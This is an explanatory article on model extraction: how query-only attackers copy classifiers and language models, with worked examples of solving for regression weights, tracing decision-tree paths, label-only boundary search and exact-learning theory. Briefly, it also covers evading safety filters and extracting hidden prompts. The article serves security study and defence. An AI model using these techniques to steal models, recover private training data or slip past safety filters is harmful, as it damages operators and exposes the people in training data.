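# Extracting knowledge from a deployed model through queries alone, and the threat model this implies

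## What can someone who sees only a model's answers try to learn?

Many companies let the public use a machine-learning model without handing over a copy of it. The model runs on the company's servers; a user sends an input and gets an answer back. Model extraction means using such exchanges to obtain a copy of the model, or some of its parameters or design. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, trace the first such attacks to Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, who in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) copied models hosted on the online services of Amazon and BigML. (The victims were stand-ins: the researchers had trained the models in their own accounts.)

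Two kinds of model matter here. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter labels each email as spam or not spam. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. It produces sentences by repeatedly using these probabilities to choose the next token and adding that token to the text.

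Most current models of both kinds are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a set of constants and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, and the designers choose the architecture, which includes the number of layers, their width and the non-linear function. The weights and architecture determine what the network computes, and developers usually keep both private because they are expensive to produce.

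The user instead gets a prediction interface, or API, which is an address to which a program can send inputs. A query is one input together with the answer that comes back, and operators commonly charge by the query. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, or $500 per million, for models that its customers rented out to others, while 1,000 queries on BigML cost between $0.10 and $5.

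### What an answer contains

Operators differ in how much of a model's computation they return. Just before its final step, a classifier has one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Each class's probability is its confidence score.

Suppose a mail filter sorts messages into fraud, advertising and ordinary mail. For one message, it computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, which give scores of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels of answer, shown below for this message.

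| Level of answer | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | fraud |
| Label and score | fraud, 0.705 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | fraud 0.705, advertising 0.260 |
| All scores | fraud 0.705, advertising 0.260, ordinary 0.035 |
| Logits | fraud 2.0, advertising 1.0, ordinary −1.0 |

Some of these steps add less information than they seem to. With three classes, the top two scores determine the third, because all three sum to one. The logarithm of the ratio between two scores equals the difference between their logits (here about 1.0), so the full list of scores determines the logits up to a constant that they all share. Going from a label to a score adds much more information, because a label changes only when the input crosses a boundary between two classes. A score usually shifts a little with any change in the input, so it provides information about the model even far from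 a boundary. Jagielski and colleagues expect attackers to do better, in general, when answers are more detailed.

Some services may return an explanation with the label, such as a map of the regions of the picture that most influenced it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of attacks on image classifiers, counts explanations as a separate kind of output. Interfaces may also give the user more control over the input. Tramèr and colleagues found services that accepted inputs with some features left blank, and exploited this in some of their attacks.

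The least detailed answer a language model can give is plain text. An interface may also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the chosen token or to a few alternatives. It may also accept a logit bias, which lets the user raise or lower the logits of specific tokens before the model picks one. Both have ordinary uses, such as measuring a model's confidence or keeping an unwanted word out of its text.

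### Access and threat models

A user with black-box access to a model can only send inputs and see outputs, while a user with white-box access has the weights and architecture and can run, inspect and change the model locally. In 2016, BigML let users download trained models, but Amazon and Google offered only black-box access.

Vassilev and colleagues instead define "white-box" and "black-box" by what the attacker knows. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, their black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and their gray-box attacker falls in between. But an attacker can know a lot about a model with only limited access to it. For example, if a company publishes a model's architecture but keeps its weights on a server, users know a good deal about the model but have only black-box access. It is clearer to use the two terms only for access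 and to state separately what the attacker knows.

That statement is part of a threat model, which sets out what someone wants to protect and from whom, what access, knowledge and budget the attacker has, and what counts as a successful attack. In one possible threat model for the mail filter, the operator wants to keep the decision rule secret from paying customers. A customer receives only labels, knows which features the filter reads but not its architecture, and can afford 10,000 queries. The attack succeeds if the customer builds a copy that gives the same label as the filter on 99% of everyday mail. Changing any of these items may change whether the filter is judged safe.

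An attacker may start with the target's own training data, data from the same field, unrelated data or no real data. They may also know the target's architecture, or start from a public model already trained on similar material, an advantage that Oliynyk and colleagues found papers often leave unreported. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the list of classes can generally learn it by watching which labels the model returns, while the exact features the model takes as input are harder to infer.

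The query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make, or the money and time available for them. In the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, it ranges from under 10,000 queries to over a million. They caution that these figures are the most queries each paper's experiments used, and an attack may have reached its final quality with far fewer. The count also doesn't reflect how hard the target model was to copy.

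Of 47 papers on copying image classifiers, only a small fraction stated a threat model explicitly, and some of those never tested the one they stated. Oliynyk and colleagues therefore reconstructed the attacker's knowledge from the experiments and sorted the papers into 24 combinations of data, type of answer and architecture. A quarter of the combinations had not been studied at all, and the most popular one held at most 11 papers. Attacks can be compared fairly only within one combination, so a claim that one method beats another is often based on comparing attackers who started with different knowledge.

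### Targets and motives

The most modest target is the decision rule, which determines which inputs lead to which class. A person can learn that a filter blocks every message with a certain pair of words without knowing how the server reaches that result. The weights are a more valuable target, since anyone who has both the weights and the architecture has the rule for every input and the model's internal workings. The architecture can also be a target by itself, because it records design decisions that took the developer time and money.

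A language model has far too many possible inputs for an attacker to record its output for each one, and the attacker may want only a particular ability, such as writing code. Attackers usually collect the target's answers and train their own model, called a surrogate, to imitate them. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a language model's ability to act as a judge, divides attacks on language models into those that reproduce behaviour and those that recover internal components such as weights or design. The second kind is much harder. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of them, though some components can be recovered.

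An attacker may also try to learn about a model's training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes attacks that recover such text word for word through queries. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with some sensitive attribute.

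Zhao and colleagues add hidden prompts to the list. These are instructions that an application's builder places before the user's text. They are part of the application, not the model's weights, but they can also have commercial value.

Two of the three motives that Tramèr and colleagues name for copying a model are avoiding charges and learning about private training data. A customer who copies a model can use the copy without paying. The operator can lose more than the missing fees suggest, because some services recover the cost of training through later charges for predictions. A copy also helps an attacker learn about private training data, because many attacks on such data work better against a model that the attacker holds. Certain types of model store training examples as part of their parameters, so copying one can reveal those examples directly.

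The remaining motive is evasion. People try to get past spam filters, malware detectors and fraud detectors, and someone who knows the rule such a classifier uses can look for inputs that it lets through. The same motive can apply to a safety filter that screens requests to a language model.

Jagielski and colleagues group the motives into theft, which means copying the product, and reconnaissance, which means learning enough about the model to attack it later. The public disputes over language models are about theft. Zhao and colleagues report allegations that some AI developers built cheaper rivals by copying commercial models through their interfaces, but acknowledge that particular claims are contested.

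### Three measures of success

A thief and a scout can look at the same copy and disagree about whether it is any good. Jagielski and colleagues supply a definition for each of them, and a stricter one besides. Write f(x) for the target's scores on an input x, g(x) for the copy's scores, and arg max for the class with the highest score. Then:

- Task accuracy = Pr[arg max g(x) = y], where the input x and its true class y come from the distribution of real cases.
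- Fidelity = Pr[arg max g(x) = arg max f(x)], where x comes from a stated distribution of inputs.
- Functional equivalence: g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x.

Task accuracy measures how often the copy's answers are correct, while fidelity measures how closely they match the target's answers, including the target's mistakes. The definition of fidelity allows other measures of similarity, but the paper uses agreement on the label. Researchers estimate both by counting correct answers and matches over a set of test cases.

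Take 100 cases with two possible classes, and two copies of one target.

| | Right answers | Same answer as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 | 100 |
| Copy A | 92 | 88 |
| Copy B | 89 | 99 |

With two classes, whenever a copy and the target disagree, exactly one of them is right. Copy A disagrees with the target on 12 cases and gets two more right overall, so it must correct seven of the target's ten mistakes and make five new ones. Copy B disagrees on one case, which it gets wrong, and repeats all ten of the target's mistakes.

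Copy A is the better choice for someone who wants a good product, because it does the job better than the original. Copy B is more useful for predicting the target's behaviour, since it agrees with the target 99 times to copy A's 88. The gap is wider for an evader, who is looking for the target's mistakes, because copy B reproduces all ten of them and copy A only three.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it covers. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for small pictures of clothing, using the target's own answers as training labels. When the copies shared none of the target's random choices in training, they agreed with it on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures but on only 60.2% of inputs made of random values. The inputs that matter depend on the attacker's goal. An attacker attempting membership inference needs agreement on natural inputs,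 including unusual ones, while an attacker preparing evasion needs it on slightly altered inputs. Terms also vary between papers. Tramèr and colleagues use "extraction accuracy" to mean agreement with the target, which is fidelity, and report it separately for realistic inputs and for inputs drawn evenly from the whole range.

Functional equivalence requires the copy to agree with the target on every input, so it doesn't depend on a distribution. It doesn't require identical weights, because different weights can produce the same answers. Suppose one ReLU unit multiplies its input by 2 and the next layer multiplies the unit's output by 3. If these weights become 4 and 1.5, every positive input is still multiplied by six and every negative one still gives zero, so no query can tell the two networks apart. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the answers either. Queries can therefore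 identify at most the family of networks that answer as the target does, and a functionally equivalent copy is one member of that family.

Even confirming such a success can be infeasible. A test set can show that two networks differ, but agreement on it does not show that they match on all other inputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even for someone who holds the weights of both, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. Vassilev and colleagues cite this result as showing that extraction itself is NP-hard, but the theorem concerns only the worst case of comparing two networks. It does not rule out that an attacker could copy particular kinds of network exactly and efficiently.

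## How can a few answers reveal a simple classifier exactly?

Logistic regression is a simple classifier that an attacker can copy exactly with little more than school algebra. It sorts inputs into two classes. For an input with d features, x₁ to x_d, the model multiplies each feature by its own weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the intercept β. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), then converts this total into a confidence score between 0 and 1:

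score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β)

The predicted class changes where the score crosses 0.5, which is where the total crosses zero. Every prediction service that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed in 2016 supported logistic regression, and nearly all returned the score along with the label.

### Solving for the weights

The logistic function has an inverse, ln(p/(1 − p)), so anyone who receives a score p can recover the total behind it:

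w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + β = ln(p/(1 − p))

The attacker chose the features and can compute the right-hand side. Only the d weights and the intercept are unknown, and the equation is linear in them, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two features, with weights of 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the weights or the intercept sends three queries.

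| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | Total recovered | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. If the third query had been (2, 0), its equation would have followed from the first two and w₂ would have stayed unknown. Inputs chosen at random almost always avoid this problem.

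The attacker can pick all the inputs in advance and send them as a single batch. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a model trained on a million records takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a thousand.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on models for six data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their scores differed from the target's by less than a billionth. At Google's prices, each copy would have cost less than $0.10. The average reflects the choice of data sets more than the attack, because four of the six had ten features or fewer and the other two had over a hundred.

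Suppose the operator rounds each score to two decimals. The three answers become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38, and the same steps give weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49. The copy's decision boundary is x₂ = 1.994x₁ + 0.5, while the target's is x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5. The copy's scores are slightly off, but if both features range from −1 to 1, its labels differ from the target's on only about 4 inputs in 10,000.

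Rounding causes larger errors when scores are close to 0 or 1. An error of 0.005 in the score shifts the recovered total by about 0.02 when the score is near 0.5, but by roughly 0.5 when it is near 0.99. A score that rounds to 1.00 has no usable inverse. An attacker can avoid much of this problem by choosing inputs with middling scores, or by sending extra queries and fitting the weights to all the answers together.

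### More classes and hidden layers

A regression model for c classes has a set of weights and an intercept for each class, which makes c(d + 1) unknowns. Each query returns c scores. Every score depends on the totals for all the classes, so the attacker can't invert one function to get one total. Tramèr and colleagues describe the resulting equations as non-linear, with no analytic solution.

For softmax regression, queries can reveal only how the weights differ between classes, not the weights themselves. The logarithm of the ratio of two classes' scores is the difference between their logits, which is linear in the weights. If the service returns all the scores precisely enough, d + 1 queries determine the weight differences for a model with d input features, and the scores depend only on those differences. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) uses the same relation to recover approximate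 logits from the scores of three larger models.

The shortcut fails for one-vs-rest regression, which trains a separate logistic regression for each class and then scales the scores to sum to one. Taking logarithms of those scores doesn't remove the logistic functions. The shortcut also fails for a neural network with a hidden layer. The first layer's weights are inside a non-linear function, and the second layer's weights multiply the result, so the unknowns no longer appear separately.

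For these models, the attacker can use numerical optimisation. They start with a guess at the weights, compute the scores it gives on the queried inputs, measure how far these are from the target's scores, and adjust the weights to shrink the gap. They repeat this until the gap stops shrinking. Developers train such models in essentially the same way, but with true labels in place of the target's scores. For multiclass regression, a standard adjustment to the measure of error guarantees a single best solution, which the procedure will reach. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and the procedure can get stuck at weights that fit the answers imperfectly.

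Tramèr and colleagues compared the two cases on a public data set with 105 features and five classes. The softmax model had 530 unknowns, and 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on every tested input. Even 265 queries gave 99.96% agreement on realistic inputs. The neural network had one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknowns. One query per unknown gave 98.68% agreement, and five per unknown, or 11,125 queries, gave 99.96%. Each calculation took less than four minutes on a laptop.

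An average of about 54,100 queries was enough to produce copies of such networks that matched the originals on all tested inputs. This result is weaker than the one for two-class logistic regression, where the equations have only one solution, so the copy has the same weights as the target.

The attacker also had to know what kind of model to fit. When Tramèr and colleagues copied the softmax model as a neural network with 1,000 hidden units, they used ten times as many queries and got only 99.5% agreement. Nguyen (2017), in *Attacking Machine Learning Models as Part of a Cyber Kill Chain*, points out that attackers would struggle to guess how many layers a network has and how many units are in each. In 2016, the services often supplied this kind of information in their documentation or alongside the model.

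### The test on Amazon

Amazon's service used logistic regression and returned scores with 16 significant digits. Tramèr and colleagues copied one of their own models, which recognised handwritten digits and had 64 features and ten classes. They used 650 queries, one for each unknown. The attack took 70 seconds and cost $0.07.

Amazon's default settings made the task harder because the service transformed the inputs before applying the regression. It divided the range of each numerical feature into bins and gave each bin its own weight. The attacker didn't know where the bins began and ended, so Tramèr and colleagues varied one feature at a time and looked for jumps in the score, which showed that the value had crossed into another bin. The bins held equal shares of the training data, so their edges also revealed something about how that data was distributed.

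The next step was easier because queries could leave features blank. Amazon set everything derived from a blank feature to zero, so a query with only one feature filled in gave an equation with few unknowns. For a model that predicted income, finding the bins and solving the equations took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The copies of this model and of the digits model matched the originals on every tested input. Amazon documented only part of its processing, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed the rest and checked which guesses produced a working copy. They told the affected services about the attacks in February 2016, and the figures describe the services as they were then.

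### Finding the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, so an attacker has no weights to solve for. Starting at the root, the input passes through nodes that each test one feature, such as whether a size is above 40, and follows the matching branches to a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same score, so a small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged and gives the attacker no equation.

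But scores often differ from leaf to leaf, because each leaf's score depends on how well the tree classified the training examples that reached it. The label and score together can therefore identify the leaf. Tramèr and colleagues based their path-finding attack on this, and illustrated it with a small tree that uses an object's colour and its size on a scale from 0 to 100.

The attacker starts with a red object of size 50 and notes the label and score, then keeps the colour fixed and tries sizes 0 and 100. Both answers differ from the first, so the tree must test size. To find where the leaf changes between 0 and 50, the attacker tries 25, sees which half contains the change, and keeps halving the range. Locating a threshold to within 0.001 on this scale takes about 17 queries. Searching both sides of 50 this way finds thresholds at 40 and 60.

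The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries every colour, and only red gives the original answer. The first leaf therefore holds red objects with sizes above 40 and up to 60. Each unfamiliar answer came from another leaf, so the attacker repeats the procedure from the input that produced it, until no new leaves appear. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the square of the number of leaves.

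BigML's treatment of blank features allowed a version of the attack that needed fewer queries. If the tree reached a test on a blank feature, it stopped and returned that node's label and score. An entirely blank query therefore identified the root. The attacker could then fill in one feature at a time, and only the feature tested at the root would move the input to another node. Repeating this at each new node exposed the tree layer by layer.

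The table gives results for four of the eight BigML trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested, with agreement measured on realistic inputs.

| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct label-score pairs | No blanks | Blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 queries, 100% | 1,150 queries, 100% |
| How someone likes their steak | 193 | 28 | 3,652 queries, 92.45% | 4,013 queries, 100% |
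| Whether an email is spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 queries, 87.20% | 21,808 queries, 99.70% |
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 101,057 queries, 100% | 29,609 queries, 100% |

They ran the loan-risk attack online, using one of their accounts to query a model in another. The 1,150 queries took about ten and a half minutes. For the wider comparison, they downloaded public trees and simulated the service on their own computer.

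In the steak and spam trees, some leaves share both a label and a score. If changing one feature moves the input between two such leaves, the answer stays the same and the attacker misses the split. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025), a paper on copying trees by disturbing the hardware they run on, explains that trees that predict a number, such as a house price, are easier targets because each leaf usually returns a different value. It also notes that an operator can block the version of the attack that needs fewer queries by rejecting inputs with blank features.

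### Rounding or withholding the scores

BigML already rounded its scores to five decimals. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the scores of softmax models to four or five decimals, the attack worked as well as before. At two or three decimals it worked less well, but still far better than an attack that used labels alone. Rounding weakened the attack more on trees that predicted a class, because it makes different leaves look the same. On two of these trees, the attack weakened only when scores were rounded to two decimals, but on the others, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened it. On trees that predicted a number, rounding the confidence score made no difference because the prediction alone identified the leaf.

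An operator can also return only labels. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats this as the standard case and calls services that return anything more "leaky servers". A label shows the attacker which side of a boundary an input is on, though it doesn't provide an equation. Tramèr and colleagues used the target's labels to train copies. In their most efficient version for regression models, they trained a first copy on random inputs, queried the target on the inputs that copy classified with the least confidence, and trained again.

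The averages below compare this approach with equation solving. The neural network copies in the label-only column come from random inputs, because choosing inputs more carefully helped little there.

| Model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 queries, 100% agreement | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Softmax regression | 260 queries, 100% agreement | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
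| Network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries, 99.16% |

For two-class models, an older method that searches directly for the decision boundary recovered the weights more accurately, with about 2,050 queries. Withholding scores meant that an attacker needed 20 to 100 times as many queries, depending on the model and how close a copy the attacker wanted. This gave the simplest models very little protection at 2016 prices, since 26,000 queries cost $13 at Google's minimum price. For neural networks, Tramèr and colleagues doubted that copying would still be cheaper than paying for honest use.

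Nguyen argues that, price aside, thousands of queries are too many to be practical against a target whose operators are watching for attacks. This objection is reasonable for the attacks on trees and networks, but much less so for an attack that needs 41 queries. Nguyen also concedes that an attacker may be content with 90% agreement, which could take far fewer queries, and that a perfect copy may be out of date within a week if the operator keeps adjusting the model.

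Tramèr and colleagues did not test trees with labels only, but Sander, Rabich and colleagues did ten years later in *TrEEStealer* (2026). They ran the original path-finding code on ten trees they had trained on BigML with its default settings. The attack could use neither confidence scores nor blank features. On the eight trees that predicted a class, the best copies agreed with the target on between 54% and 95% of inputs. The highest figure came from a tiny tree with nine leaves, and the lowest from a tree with only two classes, where random guessing would give about 50%. The attack fully recovered one of the two trees that predicted a number, after 28,088 queries, and reached the experiment's one-hour time limit on the other.

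Sander and colleagues conclude that withholding scores can effectively prevent path finding. They were presenting a rival attack that also uses information leaking from the processor, so they had no particular reason to make path finding work as well as possible. Still, the result is expected, because without scores all leaves with the same label look alike. Trees may still be vulnerable when a service returns only labels. The 2018 paper on active learning also includes an attack on trees that doesn't use scores to identify leaves. Wang and colleagues report that it needed more queries than path finding but did better on trees whose leaves share labels, while Sander and colleagues call the improvement slight.

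An operator who withholds scores can still reveal the same information by explaining decisions. Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, which is a similar input that would have received a different label. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy a tree from such explanations if each counterfactual is the nearest possible input with a different label. The attacker asks for the counterfactual to the input at the centre of the feature space. The features that differ between the two inputs show where the tree splits. The attacker divides the space there and repeats the process in each part until no part contains a counterfactual.

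In their experiments, this produced exact copies with orders of magnitude fewer queries than path finding. It also worked on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Path finding can't handle these because the combined answer doesn't identify a leaf in any one tree, and Tramèr and colleagues had suspected that such combinations would be harder to copy. However, the new attack requires a service that returns the nearest counterfactual, not just a near one, and lets the user restrict the search to a chosen part of the feature space.

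## What changes when the system follows a deterministic rule?

The attacks on regressions and decision trees all depended on the target giving the same answer to the same input every time. People often call such a system deterministic, but they also use the word for two other properties, which help an attacker in different ways.

A deterministic rule always gives the same answer to the same input. A three-line spam rule is deterministic, and so is a neural network with billions of weights if nothing in the system adds randomness. An attacker therefore never needs to repeat a query to such a system.

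A simple or handwritten rule isn't necessarily deterministic, though people may use the word to mean either. A tax office could write a one-line rule that picks one return in fifty at random for inspection, and the same return could then get different answers on different days. Simplicity helps an attacker because it reduces the number of rules the system could be following, and because simple rules often have a structure that well-chosen queries can exploit.

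"Deterministic" can also mean that a rule stays the same over time. A spam filter that its operator retrains every night may still give the same answer to the same email between updates. If the rule never changes, an attacker can combine answers from different days and keep using the finished copy. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how an adversary can learn about a classifier through queries, and assumed that the classifier was fixed. They left open whether knowledge of a frequently retrained filter would be of any use after retraining.

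### Ruling out candidates

Suppose a lender approves every applicant with an annual income of at least T dollars, where T is a secret whole number from 1 to 100,000. An attacker submits an application with an income of $50,000. If the lender approves it, T is at most 50,000; otherwise, T is at least 50,001. Either answer rules out half of the 100,000 candidates. If the attacker keeps halving the range, as path finding does with a tree's thresholds, 25,000 candidates remain after two queries, 98 after ten and one after 17.

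Each noise-free answer permanently eliminates every candidate rule that disagrees with it. How many it eliminates depends on the query. An application with an income of $100,000 would succeed under every candidate rule, so it would eliminate none. Trying incomes one dollar at a time could take 99,999 queries.

A counting argument shows that no method can beat 17 in the worst case. If each query has k possible answers, q queries can produce at most k^q different sequences of answers. Two candidates that produce the same sequence look identical to the attacker. To tell N candidates apart, the attacker therefore needs k^q to be at least N, which means

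q ≥ log N / log k

For 100,000 thresholds and yes/no answers, this gives 16.6, which rounds up to 17 queries. If the lender instead returned a score from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, there would be 101 possible answers and the bound would fall to three queries. Three queries might not be enough, because the number needed depends on how the scores vary with income.

The halving search cannot recover from a wrong answer, because it never returns to a candidate it has ruled out. A change in the rule can have the same effect. Suppose T is 30,000, so the first application succeeds and the attacker discards every threshold above 50,000. If the lender then raises T to 60,000, every later application fails and the search ends at 50,000. Repeating the first application would expose the change, since the lender would now reject it.

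Once the attacker has found a threshold, tracking a small change to it takes only a few more queries. If the lender moves T by at most $500 in either direction, there are 1,001 possible values, and ten queries are enough to find the new one.

### Finding a boundary from labels

Lowd and Meek extended this search to linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. An example is two-class logistic regression with the scores withheld. Their method needs one input from each class to start.

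The earlier regression labels an input positive when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. The attacker knows that (1, 0) is positive and (−1, 1) is negative, and changes one feature at a time to turn the first input into the second. Lowering x₁ from 1 to −1 is enough to make the label negative, so x₁ must have a positive weight. The attacker provisionally sets this weight to 1.

Next, the attacker keeps x₂ at zero, repeatedly halves the range between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and finds that the label changes at x₁ = −0.25. This point is on the boundary, where the total is zero. Lowering x₁ by one unit, to −1.25, gives a total of −1 in the attacker's units.

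The attacker then varies x₂ from there and finds that the label changes again at x₂ = −2. Lowering x₂ by two units raised the total by one, so the weight of x₂ is −0.5. The intercept must be 0.25 for the total to be zero at the first boundary point.

The copy, x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.25, is exactly half the original formula. It gives the same label on every input, because halving the total never changes its sign. For the same reason, no number of labels can reveal the scale of the weights. The scores do depend on the scale. For the input (0, 0), the original gives 0.622, while the logistic function applied to the copy's total gives 0.562. One exact score for any input off the boundary would be enough to recover the scale.

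Extracting a classifier with 40 features takes 40 such searches, one along each feature. Twenty queries can narrow a range to about a millionth of its original length, so the searches take 800 queries, plus at most 40 to find a first feature that affects the output. If the system returned exact scores, the attacker would need only 41 queries.

At this precision, an attacker who sees only labels can't use many fewer queries. The boundary depends on 40 independent numbers, because the 40 weights and the threshold matter only relative to one another. If each number can take about a million values (2²⁰), there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible boundaries, and the counting bound is also 800 queries. Lowd and Meek prove that the number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so each further decimal digit requires three or four more queries per feature.

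Tramèr and colleagues used Lowd and Meek's boundary search, which took about 2,050 queries on average, or 50 for each unknown parameter. Extracting their largest model took 5,650 queries. With fewer queries, training a copy on well-chosen labelled inputs worked better, because the search gives poor results until the attacker can make enough queries to run it along every feature.

The method also needs features that the attacker can vary freely and continuously. If a service converts inputs into other features before classifying them, the attacker may not be able to change one feature at a time. Tramèr and colleagues found that training a copy on labels still worked about as well then.

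Many features are yes/no rather than continuous, such as whether an email contains a given word. Lowd and Meek prove that, for linear classifiers with only yes/no features, it is NP-hard to decide whether a given feature can ever change the label. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the others brings the total almost exactly to the threshold. Finding such a combination can be as hard as picking numbers from a long list that add up to a given sum.

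An evader may not need to learn the whole rule. Lowd and Meek tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with an attacker who wanted to get a message through with few changes. When the attacker could use 23,000 common English words, the median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude the 16% and 28% of runs, respectively, in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. They designed the method to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam filtering could reduce the query counts considerably.

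### One secret string among a million

Some rules with yes/no features are easy to learn exactly. Suppose an application form has 20 yes/no questions, and the system accepts it only if certain questions have the required answers, such as yes to question 2, no to question 4 and yes to question 5. Lowd and Meek show how to find such a rule from one accepted form. The attacker flips each answer in turn, restoring it before flipping the next. If a flip leads to rejection, that question is part of the rule. Testing every question takes 20 queries.

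The counting bound is also 20. If the rule has the accepted form, each of the 20 questions is either part of it or irrelevant, so there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidate rules.

Now suppose the system accepts one secret string of 20 yes/no answers and rejects everything else. There are again 1,048,576 candidates, and the system is just as deterministic. But *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), a theoretical paper on learning from different kinds of questions, proves that finding the string can take 1,048,575 queries. Each "no" rules out only the string just tried, so no query can split the candidates in half, and the answer may be "no" until only one string is left. If the operator picks the string at random, the attacker needs about half a million tries on average.

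The secret-string rule is also a pattern, but one that involves all 20 questions. The attacker in the first case succeeds quickly because they start with an accepted form. In the second case, an accepted form would be the secret itself. One accepted example can therefore save a million queries, and an attacker on an ordinary service usually has one. Lowd and Meek consider it reasonable to assume that, in most domains, an adversary knows one input of each class.

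Having an example of each class doesn't always help. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that labels exactly two inputs as harmless. Someone who knows one of them still has to find the other by luck or by trying every input. The rule fits in two lines, so even a short rule can take many queries to discover.

This protection covers the secret string but not the system's everyday behaviour. A copy that rejects everything agrees with the target on all but one of the 1,048,576 possible inputs, so its fidelity on inputs drawn uniformly from that set is above 99.9999%. An attacker can therefore make a high-fidelity copy without sending any queries, while learning almost nothing about which input the system accepts.

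### Learning with counterexamples

In Angluin's theory of exact learning, the learner must eventually stop and name exactly the right rule, which is a stricter goal than high fidelity. In a membership query, the learner asks which class a chosen input belongs to, just as it would when querying a service that returns only labels. (Membership queries are unrelated to membership inference.) In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule. The teacher, the theory's term for whoever answers, either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample, an input on which the proposed rule and the true one disagree.

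Counterexamples can be very informative. If the learner proposes that the secret-string system rejects everything, the only possible counterexample is the secret string. More generally, the learner can propose a rule that classifies each input as most of the remaining candidates do. Any counterexample then rules out at least half of them, so about log₂ N equivalence queries are enough for any set of N candidates. However, Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of candidates is infeasible for most problems. No computer could list the 2⁸⁰⁰ boundaries in the earlier example. Boundary search uses the weights' simple arithmetic to rule out candidates without listing them.

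Angluin had already used both types of query in a 1987 algorithm, now known as L*, for learning finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of states, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. For example, an automaton can check whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones using two states, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

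To learn this automaton, L* starts with membership queries for the empty string, "0" and "1". The first two get "yes" and the third gets "no", so "1" must lead to a different state. The algorithm then tries both continuations of "1". The system rejects "10", like "1", and accepts "11", like the empty string. After these five queries, L* has a next state for each symbol in each state, so it proposes the two-state automaton and the teacher confirms it.

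If the proposal were wrong, L* would use the counterexample to find an ending that separates two strings it had treated as equivalent. It would add that ending to its tests, split the state and continue. The number of steps is at most polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

This efficiency requires both membership and equivalence queries. An automaton that accepts only one string of length n, such as a password, needs just n + 2 states, but finding that string through membership queries alone can take exponentially many queries in n. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that equivalence queries alone aren't enough either.

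A prediction service answers membership queries but doesn't tell customers whether their copy is right. Angluin's 1988 paper offers random testing as a substitute. The learner draws random inputs, gets the true label for each and looks for a disagreement with the proposed rule. If none appears, the learner accepts it. For the i-th proposed rule, the number of tests is

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up

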